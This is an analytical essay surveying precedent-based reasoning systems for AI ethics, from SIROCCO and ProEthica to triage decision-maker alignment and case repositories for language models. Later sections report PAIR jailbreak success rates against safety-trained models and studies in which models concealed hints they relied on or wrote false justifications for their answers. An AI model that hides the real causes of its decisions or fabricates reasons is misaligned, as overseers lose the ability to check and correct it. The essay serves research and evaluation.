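Two of the program's comparisons beat one of the two human ones on all three measures, but two human texts, about different pairs of cases, are too few to show how far the program was behind. In a second test, the ethicists graded five comparisons between Victor's case and others as a set, and the scores were slightly higher, at 6.7, 6.9 and 7.0. The ethicists' comments are more informative. Several complained that the program never considered how a change in the facts would matter. They also doubted some of the matches it made under broad headings, such as professional status with financial gain because both "produce benefit".

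Truth-Teller can't find a precedent, because someone has to give it both cases. McLaren's next program searched for them.

### Principles that get their meaning from cases

*Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) describes SIROCCO, a program that takes a new engineering-ethics case and retrieves past cases and provisions of the ethics code that may bear on it. Finding the right provision is difficult because a principle such as "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" doesn't specify which facts make it relevant, so a program can't simply deduce when it applies.

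In McLaren's view, experts supply this information by linking principles to particular facts when they explain their decisions. Together, these links define each principle by its examples, which philosophers call an extensional definition.

The NSPE opinions show how this happens. One provision of the code forbids engineers to reveal a client's information "except as authorized or required by law or this Code", but it doesn't say which other parts of the code trigger the exception. In case 89-7, the board admitted that its three earlier opinions on the provision had not made this clear either. It then read the provision together with the duty to protect the public, and decided that the engineer should have reported faults that could injure the occupants. In case 90-5, it applied the exception again, to structural faults and against a lawyer's instructions.

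SIROCCO uses such links to predict which principles and cases will be relevant to a new problem. When McLaren compared the program with a version that lacked the links, the full program did better. It also did better than a program that searched the full text of the cases. *Capturing the Dialectic Between Principles and Cases* also reports an experiment in which information about how the board had applied its code and past cases made a program better at identifying what was relevant.

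These results suggest that staff who correct a hospital robot should record both the principle and the fact that made it apply. "NEED prevailed" would help a later search much less than "NEED prevailed because the patient had hit their head and takes a blood thinner". But SIROCCO predicts only what is worth considering and leaves the verdict to the user. People also had to do the work of entering each case in a restricted language designed for the program. And a principle has no links to facts that no board has yet considered, such as an engineer's use of AI.

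### ProEthica

NSPE's board took up that subject in case 24-2, which is the main example in Rauch and Weber (2026), in *ProEthica*. ProEthica is a tool that helps professional ethics committees compare a situation with their code and past decisions. A language model reads the case, so nobody has to translate it by hand. An ontology, which is a set of concepts with formal definitions, restricts what the model may extract to nine kinds of component. The model makes three passes through the text, each building on the one before:

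| Pass | Component | Items found in case 24-2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Roles | 4 | Engineer |
| 1 | States | 16 | Engineer lacks AI competence |
| 1 | Resources | 29 | A provision of the NSPE code |
| 2 | Principles | 18 | Hold public safety paramount |
| 2 | Obligations | 18 | Verify AI-generated designs |
| 2 | Constraints | 18 | Cannot certify work beyond competence |
| 2 | Capabilities | 20 | Can hire specialists |
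| 3 | Events | 3 | Client requests AI design |
| 3 | Actions | 7 | Uses AI without verification |

These add up to 133 items, although the paper's text gives 134. The third pass also found 6 causal chains and 12 temporal relations, such as the request coming before the decision.

A person reviews the results of each pass. For case 24-2, the reviewer edited five definitions, adjusted one causal chain and approved three new classes of item. The vocabulary can therefore grow, but only with a reviewer's approval. The small number of changes might mean that the model read the case well, or that a reviewer faced with 133 items missed some mistakes. The demonstration did not include an expert's independent reading of the same case, which would be needed to tell the difference.

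ProEthica then looks for conflicts among the items. In case 24-2, it found tension between efficiency and competence, and between delivering on time and checking the work. It listed five alternatives the engineer did not pursue, including hiring a specialist and declining the project. Finally, it built a timeline and compared the case with 23 similar precedents.

The published text of case 24-2 includes the board's analysis and conclusions as well as the facts. This makes it useful for building a collection of precedents, but also easier for a machine to read, because the board has already named many of the principles and obligations. A committee with a new complaint would have only the facts. An interface for scenarios that users write themselves is still future work.

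ProEthica advises committees and does not plan. It may list "hire a specialist" as an option, but it doesn't work out whether one is available or what the engineer would have to do first. Rauch (2025) states in *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* that the system should help professionals decide, not replace their judgement. Its safeguards also rely on people having time to check its work, and a robot in a corridor could rarely wait for them to do so.

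### How often does it find the right case?

Many search programs compare texts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. If each case has only one embedding, comparing two cases gives a single similarity score that doesn't show what they have in common. *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027) instead uses separate embeddings for the nine components. A user can then trace a score to the named items behind it, and might see that two cases share a principle but involve different roles or actions.

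This makes a bad match easier to spot but may not prevent one. Suppose a program gave the two patients with bumped heads a perfect score of 1 on eight components but 0.9 on states, because only one of them takes a blood thinner. Averaging the nine scores would give about 0.99. A nurse who read the list of states might notice the problem, but a robot that took the highest score would not.

Rauch and Weber tested retrieval on 119 NSPE cases by checking whether the program found the precedents that the board had cited. Their structured methods found these precedents at 3 to 8 times the rate of random selection, and did better than embeddings of whole sections of text.

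How good this is depends on how often random selection succeeds. If a program picks 10 of the other 118 cases at random, it has about an 8% chance of including any particular precedent. Three to eight times that is roughly 25% to 68%. With a list of only 5 cases, the same multiples give about 13% to 34%. These figures are illustrations, not Rauch and Weber's results. A program could therefore be eight times better than chance and still miss about a third or more of the precedents. That would help a committee member who reads the suggestions critically and would otherwise search the archive by hand, but it is not dependable enough for a robot that acts on whatever it finds.

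The test may also be too harsh, because boards don't cite every relevant case. In case 90-5, the board cited 82-2 and 84-5 but not 89-7. Case 89-7 also involved an apartment building, a confidential inspection and a danger to the occupants, and it had the same verdict. A program that suggested it would get no credit. A better test might have experts judge each suggestion, including cases the board didn't cite.

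*A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026) reports a second study, in which evaluators with engineering training found each of ProEthica's five views of a case helpful. This is encouraging for a tool that people use to think through a case, but a view can seem helpful and still leave out the best precedent.

### Arguing from cases that nobody has broken into factors

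ProEthica processes its whole archive in advance. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, tried leaving the past cases as ordinary text. They combined language models with abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning, in which a past case counts as relevant only if the new situation has all of its factors. Only the new case has to come as a list of factors. The system then works in three steps:

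1. A separate language-model agent looks after each past case. It receives the new case's factors and judges whether they cover everything that matters in its own case.
2. If they do, the agent reports which of those factors its case contains. If not, it reports nothing, which keeps the details of that case private.
3. An ordinary program builds the argumentation framework from these reports and works out the answer.

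If the agents made no mistakes, the system would always give the same answer as the original method does with correctly labelled cases, so the researchers used that answer as the standard.

The researchers tested it on invented credit card applications with ten possible factors, such as a stable job or a history of late payments. A language model wrote a short description for nearly every combination of factors. They kept a description only if a model could extract exactly the same factors from it. They made 50 test sets, each with ten past cases and five new ones, which had from six to ten factors. For comparison, they gave a model all the cases in a single prompt, with or without instructions for arguing from them.

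The table gives the results for GPT-4o, averaged over the two possible default outcomes. Results for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite followed a similar pattern.

| Factors in the new case | Chance that a past case is relevant | Agents with argumentation | Single prompt | Single prompt with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 35% | 57% | 59% |
| 7 | 13% | 45% | 66% | 65% |
| 8 | 25% | 70% | 54% | 50% |
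| 9 | 50% | 84% | 48% | 26% |
| 10 | 100% | 97% | 49% | 36% |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that combining language models with formal reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows. Results from the single prompts got worse, and the model sometimes counted positive and negative factors even when told to ignore which side they favoured. But much of the improvement in the agents' column probably comes from the design of the test.

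The agents fail most often at judging relevance, because they tend to call cases relevant when they aren't. A new case with all ten factors covers every possible past case, so an agent that always answered "yes" would always be right. With six factors, that agent would be wrong about 94% of the time. Each irrelevant case the agents accept can attack the default outcome and overturn it. By a rough calculation, if the past outcomes were evenly split, a program that always gave the default would be right in over 70% of the six-factor cases, about twice as often as the agents.

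This step is hard for an agent because it has to notice what is missing from a list. Suppose a new patient has bumped their head, wants it kept secret, and takes no medicines. In the past case, a patient did the same while taking a blood thinner, and staff called a nurse. The agent should answer that the new patient's factors do not cover the past case, which requires recognising that the blood thinner matters even though the new patient's list does not mention it. The prompt in the experiment asked only whether the factor list "covers" the case, which a model could easily take to mean that the two concern the same kind of situation. A more precise question might help a good deal.

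The agents read the factors more reliably, but still not well. When a past case was relevant, they extracted its factors with about 80% accuracy, even though the descriptions were short and clear, and a model had already read them correctly once with the same prompt. If an argument depended on two precedents and the errors were independent, both readings would be right only about 64% of the time. Newer models would probably do better than the two tested, but notes written by busy hospital staff would be harder to read than these descriptions.

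Letting in too many cases might be safer than leaving some out in a system that argued as HYPO does. If the robot cited the patient on a blood thinner, someone could point out the difference and reject the precedent, but no one could discuss a case that never appeared. The agents' system doesn't allow that objection, because once an agent has judged its case relevant, it reports only the factors that the case shares with the new one. The record therefore omits the blood thinner, and no one reading it can see that the two patients differ.

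## Whose decisions go into the case base, and what if they conflict?

Suppose the hospital robot finds the better precedent for the patient with the bumped head, in which staff called a nurse for a visitor on a blood thinner. The patient could still ask who made that decision and why it should count now, and a good answer depends on where the case came from.

### What an earlier decision is worth

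| Who decided | What the decision can show | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| An expert board | Informed people discussed the case and gave reasons that others can check | The views of the people affected |
| One professional | A trained person on the spot thought this was acceptable | Whether colleagues would agree |
| A survey of the public | How common a view is among those who answered | Their reasons, and facts that only experts know |
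| The people affected | What those who bear the consequences would accept | Anyone nobody asked |

One kind of authority can't always replace another. A survey like the one behind the pill-sorting robot wouldn't help determine whether a blood thinner makes a head injury dangerous, because that is a medical question. Whether the danger justifies breaking a confidence is only partly a medical question, so a doctor's opinion carries less special weight there. If most patients on a ward agreed beforehand that robots should call a nurse in such cases, the robot would have a better answer for someone who objects, though perhaps not a sufficient one.

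Some cases are artificial and record no one's decision. *Counterfactual-Based Synthetic Case Generation* (2024) compares ways of adding such cases to a case base and applies them to two datasets on military triage (deciding which casualties to treat first). Artificial cases may fill gaps, but a planner would be wrong to cite one as proof that "we decided this way before".

### When the precedent was a mistake

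A case base can preserve errors. If staff were wrong to call a nurse in case A, robots would repeat the mistake and store their own decisions as new cases, which would make the mistake seem better supported. After a year the hospital might have 40 such cases, but if 39 of them just followed case A, they are no evidence that case A was right.

Courts have long had to deal with conflicting decisions. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares how judges decide cases with how developers shape AI models. Caputo quotes the US Supreme Court's description of following precedent as a "norm but not an inexorable command". The Court once let governments restrict speech that posed a "clear and present danger", and later replaced that test with one about "imminent lawless action". Caputo considers the replacement itself informative because it shows which features of a case came to matter.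 Congress can also pass a law that overturns a court's decision, from which courts can learn that they had extended earlier cases in the wrong direction.

A hospital could let its ethics committee overrule precedents in a similar way. It would make sense to keep an overruled case and mark it with the committee's reason, so that the robot can give that reason when someone cites the case. The committee would also have to find the 39 decisions that followed case A, which it can do only if each decision's record lists the precedents used.

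Sometimes the verdict is right but the recorded reason is too broad. Correcting the reason then narrows the precedent without reversing it.

Both remedies rely on someone noticing the problem. If the robot kept a patient's secret and the patient became ill at home a week later, the patient might never connect the two. Regular reviews would catch some of these cases, and the hospital would also need one whenever its standards changed.

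Military triage may face such a change. Wiggins (2026) describes proposals for medics in large-scale combat to stop treating the most urgent casualties first and start with the soldiers who can return to duty soonest. The argument is that winning the war quickly is the best way to heal the most people. If an army adopted this policy, many of its old triage decisions would become misleading precedents, even though nobody had made a mistake at the time.

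### A triage system for when experts disagree

Triage experts disagree even when policy stays the same. Phillips, Tanaka and Woods point out that experts may not even agree on whether a best set of decisions exists, and suggest judging an AI system by how closely it matches the consensus of human decision-makers. The In the Moment programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) instead tries to make a system decide as a particular trusted person would.

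Rauch, Addison and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Decision-Making in Difficult Scenarios*, outlined a case-based system for the programme in 2024. It was to begin with medical triage by small military units, and works roughly as follows:

1. Retrieve similar past decisions.
2. Analyse the options. The system simulates what might happen next, applies rules of thumb like those people use under pressure, and estimates the probability of facts it can't observe.
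3. Build arguments about the options. An argument contains the context, the factors for and against a decision, and a weight for the importance of each factor in that context.
4. Select a decision whose justification fits the attributes of the trusted decision-maker.

An attribute is a tendency in how someone decides. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) identifies several from earlier research and interviews with triage experts, including "protocol focus", the tendency to follow a rule instead of making exceptions. Nobody can observe a medic's mental processes directly, so Rauch and colleagues infer the attributes from the weights that seem to explain the medic's past choices.

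*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) describes the matching step in a later version. Each stored decision has a score for the relevant attribute. For each option in a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored decisions and takes a weighted average of their scores. It then picks the option whose average is closest to the trusted person's score.

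In an invented example, a medic can treat either a soldier from the medic's own unit or a civilian first. The attribute is how strongly a person favours their own unit, from 0 to 1, and the averages are simple ones:

| Option | Scores of similar past decisions | Average | Distance from a medic at 0.3 | Distance from a medic at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier first | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
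| Civilian first | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The program treats the civilian first on behalf of one medic and the soldier first on behalf of the other. In HYPO or the reason model, a precedent for treating the soldier would count in favour of doing so again. In this program, it only indicates what sort of person makes that choice. The program could truthfully tell the civilian, "A medic like ours would have done the same", but the civilian would probably want to know why the soldier's unit mattered.

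### How well the matching works

Rauch and colleagues report no tests in their 2024 outline. According to Mainali and colleagues, a fuller version that Matthew Molineaux and others published that year improved the match with target decision-makers in simulated military triage.

Mainali and colleagues then moved the method to health insurance and compared it with language models. The systems had to choose among four insurance plans on behalf of three people with low, medium and high tolerance for risk. There were 1,000 test questions for each person. The case-based program had 5,000 training examples, while the language models had only written instructions:

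| System | Choices that matched |
|---|---|
| Case-based program | 89.2% |
| GPT-4 | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | 89.5% |

The gap between GPT-5 and the case-based program is about nine answers out of 3,000. The case-based program did somewhat better for the person with medium risk tolerance. Mainali and colleagues suggest that a moderate attitude is hard to describe in a prompt without borrowing words from the extremes, whereas a numerical program can be set to any value. But the three people were invented, and a neural network estimated how much risk tolerance each choice implied. The test shows that the program can match a numerical target, which is easier than reproducing a real person's judgement.

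In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues measured how 64 US military medical staff made triage decisions, then showed them decisions by AI systems that resembled them to different degrees. Participants trusted more closely matched systems more, although the correlation was weak (about 0.2). When choosing which system to delegate to, they preferred the matched one to an unadjusted one 85% of the time. McVay and colleagues mention language models such as Mistral and DeepSeek but not case-based reasoning, so these results are little evidence about whether citing precedents would increase trust.

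British scientists ran a similar trial with DARPA in October 2025, at an army barracks in Colchester and the air base at Brize Norton. According to Langford in the *UK Defence Journal*, they measured each participant's priorities, such as saving the most lives or favouring people in certain roles. They set up an AI "lead medic" to share those priorities or depart from them, and asked participants whether they would delegate decisions to it. Participants learned only after the exercise that the medic was an AI. This helps separate their opinion of the decisions from their opinion of machines, but they might have been less willing to delegate if they had known. The analysis was still under way when Langford wrote, and the article gives no results.

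### Does a match justify the choice?

The best argument for matching is that someone has to decide, even when experts can't agree. If several options are acceptable, it seems reasonable for a medic who can't be everywhere to have a system decide as the medic would. The medic is trained, knows the system's settings and can take responsibility for the result. Commanders and senior doctors already delegate to people whose judgement resembles their own.

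But in these trials, people trusted a system that shared their priorities, and they would do so even if those priorities were bad. McVay and colleagues measured, among other attributes, how far a person favours casualties from their own unit. A medic who strongly favours them may trust a machine that does the same, and casualties from other units have no say in whether it is trusted.

*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief are both hurt, the thief more seriously. An unadjusted language model treats the thief first because of the worse injuries. When the researchers set the model to match someone who gives great weight to moral desert, it treats the other person first and explains, in keeping with that setting, that this person has more "moral merit". But *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* defines fairness, another attribute that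 a trusted medic might have, as valuing nobody more because of their prior actions. A model set to match a different medic could therefore treat the same casualties in the opposite order and explain its choice just as fluently.

People also make choices under pressure that they later regret. *Position* (2026), which calls for AI that mirrors human reasoning, includes survey questions about life-or-death decisions such as allocating kidneys. One option is an AI that reasons as the respondent would want to "if you had sufficient time and information", and that the respondent can modify. This is a better target than a record of choices made under pressure, but it is harder to measure, and thoughtful people could still want different things.

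Matching is easiest to defend as a way of choosing among acceptable options, but it then needs a separate test of what is acceptable.

### Checking a decision against professional guidelines

A profession's own rules could supply such a test. Rauch, Molineaux and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Based Ethics for Decision-Maker Alignment*, start from the view that an AI system doing a professional's job should be at least as competent as the people who usually do it. They check a system's decisions against formal rules. Their example is the guidelines for Tactical Combat Casualty Care, a standard for treating people wounded in battle. Because guidelines can't cover every situation and are sometimes impossible to follow, the check accepts a justified departure from the rules if analogous past decisions support it.

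Suppose the guidelines call for moving a casualty to a hospital at once, but the system decides to keep the casualty where they are because a storm has grounded the helicopters. The decision breaks the rule, so the check looks for similar departures in past cases. It finds that an experienced medic once did the same in a storm, and it accepts the decision. If the weather were clear, the old case would not be relevantly similar, even if the injuries were identical.

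Precedent has a smaller role here than in the matching system. The guideline provides the general standard, and the past case shows that competent people recognized an exception. A medic could dispute either what the guideline requires or whether the exception applies.

The weakness is that departures can accumulate. If medics have skipped a tedious check for years, the case base will contain plenty of support for skipping it again. Likewise, if they often treated thieves last, their decisions could make the choice in *ALIGN* look like an accepted exception to treating the worst injured first. Comparing a choice with past cases is therefore only as reliable as the process that decides which departures were justified, and it seems wise to admit only those that someone has reviewed.

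### Reasoning from precedents that contradict each other

Until decisions are reviewed, a case base may contain some that can't both be right. The original reason model can't handle this, because it requires the cases to be consistent. *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* (Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh, 2025) uses a weaker rule from Canavotto that permits a decision if it creates no new contradictions.

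In their example, a person who has gone to work abroad wants to change the country where they pay income tax, and the home country objects.

| | For the home country | For the worker | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Away only one month | Permanent job abroad | Home country, because of the short stay |
| Case 2 | Away only one month | Permanent job and bank account abroad | Worker, because of the job |
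| New case | Away only one month, still owns a house at home | Permanent job abroad | Undecided |

Case 1 ranks the short stay above the job, and case 2 ranks the job above the short stay. A court can still reason about the new case by checking each possible decision:

- A decision for the home country creates no new contradiction. Case 1 already favoured that side on the short stay alone, and the house makes its position stronger.
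- A decision for the worker would rank the job above the short stay and the house together. Case 1 implies the opposite, and case 2 doesn't cover this combination because it involved no house. The contradiction would be new.

The court must therefore decide for the home country. To explain why, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues build arguments from parts of the situation. For each part, they use the largest set of precedents that gives a definite answer. An argument can attack another that gives the opposite answer and takes fewer facts into account. One of the resulting explanations runs as follows:

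1. The worker was away only one month, which favours the home country.
2. The worker also had a permanent job abroad, and case 2 decided for the worker in spite of a short stay.
3. The worker also kept a house at home, and with that fact included, case 1 favours the home country and case 2 doesn't apply.

There is no counterargument to the third argument, so the first one stands. The explanation is useful because it identifies the house as the deciding fact.

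The hospital could use the same method. In case A, staff called a nurse because NEED outweighed SECRECY. Suppose that in a later case with NEED, SECRECY and LATE, a nurse decided to tell no one and recorded SECRECY alone as the reason, which conflicts with case A. If a new patient needs help, asks for secrecy and takes a blood thinner, the robot must still call a nurse. The blood thinner strengthens the side that won in case A, and it was absent from the later case.

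This rule always leaves at least one permissible decision, which matters for a robot that has to act. But contradictions weaken the protection that precedents give. With only case A on file, the robot had to call for any patient with just NEED and SECRECY. After the second case, it may call or not, so one careless entry can remove a duty to every later patient in that position. The rule also gives no way to tell which of the two cases was the mistake, so the ethics committee would still have to overrule one of them.

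Fungwacharakorn and colleagues have not yet worked out how to explain cases where both decisions are permissible, though they suggest explaining each one separately. This would suit triage, where an accurate explanation may have to show that the precedents support two different choices.

### Case repositories for language models

The same questions about authority arise when developers use cases to guide language models. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, proposed collecting cases with judgements about how an AI should respond, to complement the general principles that developers already use. They began with legal advice:

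1. They gathered 33 questions that people might ask an AI, many of them from an online legal forum.
2. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which type of response would be appropriate, from refusing to giving a specific answer, and which facts would affect their choice.
3. A language model wrote new versions of each question by varying those facts.
4. Members of the public would rate how appropriate and how harmful each response was, and correct cases that made no sense.

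In one question, the owner of a mobile game company that sells user data asks for a legal strategy. The experts wanted to know, among other things, whether any users were children and whether advertisers also collected data. The language model then wrote one version in which the advertisers collect no data, one in which they collect it separately, and one in which they share it with the company.

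This divides the work sensibly, since experts identify the facts that matter and the public judges the responses. But because the public's ratings are numbers from 1 to 5, a model could learn from the repository that people disliked a response without learning why. The pill-sorting robot's table has the same gap.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, used past decisions to guide both people and language models in judgements that depend on social standards. They found that treating the retrieved decisions as binding helped, as did retrieving more of them. Their aim was consistency, though, and a model that must follow past decisions must also follow the mistaken ones.

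Caputo assesses the repository proposal in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*. The essay supports the general idea, because examples give a word like "fairness" more definite content than a principle alone can. Caputo has also begun working with the team behind the proposal, and reports that nobody had yet used the repository to train a model. The essay makes two main criticisms:

- Any two cases are alike in countless ways, and the repository doesn't specify which likenesses a model should rely on when it meets a new case. Its developers therefore can't fully predict what the model will do.
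- Experts choose which facts to vary before the public sees anything, so a concern that no expert shares may never appear in a case.

Caputo would drop the experts from that early stage. Members of the public would choose principles, a language model would write cases to test those principles, and people would judge the cases and give their reasons. If people who started from different principles agreed about a case, the model could rely on their verdict without resolving their disagreement about principles. The public would also deliberate about which similarities between cases should count, somewhat as a legislature corrects the courts.

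Asking people for reasons would be a clear improvement, but removing the experts could leave out important facts. Few members of the public would think to vary whether a patient with a bumped head takes a blood thinner, and a model trained on a repository without that fact would learn to treat patients who take one the same as patients who don't. Letting the public add facts to the experts' list would probably be better.

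Public judgement also raises the problem of majority rule. Caputo discusses an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which about 1,000 people helped to write principles for a model. Two groups disagreed on important points, and the larger group's principles prevailed for everyone. Averaging the ratings in a case repository could have the same effect. If 70% of people think a robot should override a plea for secrecy, and the other 30% are mostly people with something to hide from their families, the average hides the views of those with the most at stake. Caputo proposes higher-level principles that protect minorities and specify when a model should give the majority's view less weight.

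### Training on cases alongside rules

In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built on an OpenAI method in which a model reasons about detailed safety rules before it answers. They compared long rules with a short set of rules plus illustrative cases. In some tests they put this material in the model's instructions, and in others they trained the model on reasoning that used it.

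The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded when an attacker used PAIR, an automated method for rewording requests until a model complies. A lower percentage is better.

| Model and method | No added reasoning | Long rules | Short rules with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, instructions | 44% | 78% | 72% |
| LLaMA-3-70B, instructions | 34% | 59% | 55% |
| Deepthought-8B, instructions | 84% | 56% | 48% |
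| LLaMA-3-8B, training | 44% | 38% | 30% |
| Deepthought-8B, training | 84% | 80% | 79% |

The version with cases beat the long rules in every row, but adding either one to the instructions made both LLaMA models easier to attack than adding neither. The version with cases also has shorter rules, which may explain some of its advantage, particularly as Jin and colleagues themselves blame long rules for making models focus too narrowly on the listed dangers and miss others.

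They then developed a training method called CADA. The model receives a harmful request, with short rules and relevant cases, and writes its reasoning and an answer. It scores −1 if it complies, 0 if it refuses without reasoning, and 1 if it refuses with reasoning. After training on 500 requests, the success rate of PAIR attacks fell from 44% to 20% for LLaMA-3-8B, but only from 84% to 76% for Deepthought-8B. Both models also answered slightly more of the safe requests in a test of excessive caution (from 88.0% to 89.1%, and from 88.8% to 91.2%), and their scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

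These are useful gains from a small amount of data, although both models are small by 2026 standards. They are weaker evidence that the models learned to reason from precedent. The reasoning score measures only whether reasoning is present, so a refusal that misapplied a case would get full marks. Jin and colleagues scored it this way because they found that the reasoning behind refusals was generally sound.

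The model should also refuse all 500 of the requests. The paper opens with an instructor who wants students to attack a practice website, a request that sounds dangerous but is legitimate in context. CADA never rewards a model for agreeing to such a request. Jin and colleagues accept that the line between safety and helpfulness is subjective, and that different uses may need a different balance of cases. A developer who adjusted the balance would have to decide who chooses it, and a hospital's patients might well choose differently from its lawyers.

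## Is the stated justification the real reason, and can anyone check it?

Suppose the hospital robot calls a nurse for the patient with the bumped head, and the patient asks why. The robot answers, "You hit your head and you take a blood thinner. Staff called a nurse for a visitor in the same position, and the danger outweighed your wish for secrecy." This is about as good an answer as the methods described so far could produce, but it could still be wrong about the facts, and even if the facts are right, it could leave out what really made the robot call.

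### Five links in one answer

The answer rests on five steps, and a different part of the system might carry out each one.

| Link | What a log can record | What someone can prove | What needs human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: the patient's head struck the door | The video, and how confident the program was | That the program gives this output for this video | What actually happened |
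| Factors: NEED and SECRECY | Each factor and the evidence for it | That the evidence meets the factor's written definition | Whether the definition is a good one, and whether a factor is missing |
| Precedent: the visitor on a blood thinner | The case, the runners-up and their scores | That no stored case scored higher | Whether the likeness matters |
| Argument: the danger outweighs secrecy | The arguments, attacks and priorities | That the winning argument follows from them | Whether the priorities are right, and whether anyone left out an argument |
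| Plan: call a nurse, then go on | The plan, the rejected plans and the robot's actions | That the plan reaches the goal if the actions work as described | Whether they work that way in this hospital |

Some systems already keep parts of this log. ProEthica, for example, lets a user trace a similarity score to the items it is based on. But every proof in the third column shows that a link is sound assuming the links before it are right.

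Suppose the patient's bag hit the door, and the program that interprets the video mistook it for the patient's head. The robot assigns NEED, finds the visitor's case, accepts the argument for calling and carries out the plan. Someone who checked the last three links would find no mistake. The robot's answer would also be word for word the same if the patient had hit their head. The person checking would need to watch the video or ask the patient to find out that the answer was wrong.

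The answer also leaves out how sure the robot was. If the program was 60% confident that it saw the patient's head hit the door, that doubt is lost once the system records the injury as a fact. Calling a nurse might still be right, since a 60% chance of a head injury is serious for someone on a blood thinner. But if the robot said "I think you hit your head, though I'm not sure," the patient would know what to dispute.

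Small error rates add up too. If each link were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all five would be right only about 77% of the time. Proving the argument and the plan correct in every case would raise this to about 86%. Raising it further would require better evidence about the world. The eldercare robot that Liao and colleagues describe had a second signal to compare with the first, so it could drop its belief that its battery was low. The hospital robot could ask the patient, "Did you hit your head?"

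### Reasons that come after the decision

Two robots could give the patient the same answer after choosing their actions in different ways. The first works out which arguments to accept and passes the action they support to its planner. The second robot's planner picks the shortest route, which happens to pass the nurses' station, where the robot automatically reports anyone it has met. A language model then searches the case base and writes a justification. The precedent is real in both cases and supports the decision equally well, but it had no influence on what the second robot did.

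A tester can tell the two robots apart by changing the fact that supposedly mattered and running the decision again. If the patient were not taking the blood thinner, the first robot would find the earlier case of a patient who took no medicines, where staff told no one, and would keep the secret. The second would still report the patient. The test can mislead when either of two reasons would have been enough on its own, because removing just one changes nothing even if the system considered both. The tester would therefore have to remove reasons together as well as one at a time.

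A separate program can construct a faithful justification. Liao and colleagues could guarantee that the eldercare robot's arguments match its principle, because both are explicit. *Position* points out that many AI systems offer nothing comparable. Methods that explain a neural network after the fact can suggest which inputs mattered most to a decision, but usually can't fully explain how the network reached it.

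*Position* reports a survey of 150 Americans about AI that helps to drive cars or allocate kidneys. More than half rated truthful explanations of how the AI actually decides as essential or very desirable, and more than half also wanted ways to adjust its reasoning.

Even the first robot could mislead the patient if it used a language model to turn its arguments into English, since the model might add or drop a reason. This translation would be a sixth link to check. Fixed sentences with blanks for the factors and the precedent would be safer, though they would sound clumsier.

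### Do language models give their real reasons?

A language model that plans or gives ethical advice often writes out its reasoning before it acts. If this text were a reliable record of how the model decided, it could serve much of the same purpose as a formal argument.

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined how 13 language models justify their choices in six classic moral dilemmas, such as whether to steal a drug for a dying spouse. They asked each question in three ways and collected three responses each time. Other language models then classified the responses using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles.

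| Stage | Models | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3: punishment, self-interest, others' expectations | 4% | About 30% |
| 4: rules and social order | 10% | About 50% |
| 5–6: social contracts, universal principles | 86% | About 20% |

The models wrote in this elevated style whatever their size and however the researchers phrased the question. Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught models to sound morally mature without the reasoning that such language normally expresses. Overall, the models' reasons broadly agreed with their choices, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers considered typical of a lower stage.

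The first finding is convincing as a description of how models write. Nearly every model produces an eloquent appeal to human dignity, so such an appeal is poor evidence of careful thought. The mismatch between reasons and choices is harder to interpret. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and a person could refuse to steal the drug out of fear of prison or out of respect for a universal principle, so it isn't clear how a choice alone can be assigned a stage. No human checked the scores, either. Even a perfect match would not have shown that the stated reasons were the real ones, since a model could choose first and then write a reason to fit.

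A more direct test is to add something to the prompt that could influence the model's answer, then check whether its explanation mentions it. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Claude's explanations were longer when they left the hint out, averaging 2,064 tokens (short pieces of text) against 1,439, so a detailed explanation is not evidence of an honest one.

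Leaving out a cause is different from inventing a reason, though. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes evidence of both. When the Anthropic researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false arguments for those answers. But Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since shown that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful under other measures. These models may have been less deceptive than they appeared in the 2025 figures, but someone reading their explanations would still not have learned about the hint.

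The reasons can also change from one step to the next. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had three models reason in four steps about 1,200 moral scenarios. Another model then scored how far each step drew on each of five ethical theories. The highest-scoring theory changed in 55% to 58% of transitions between steps, and 16% to 18% of responses kept the same one throughout. The highest score was most often about 35 points out of 100, and an even split would give each theory 20. A modest shift in emphasis could therefore change which theory came first.

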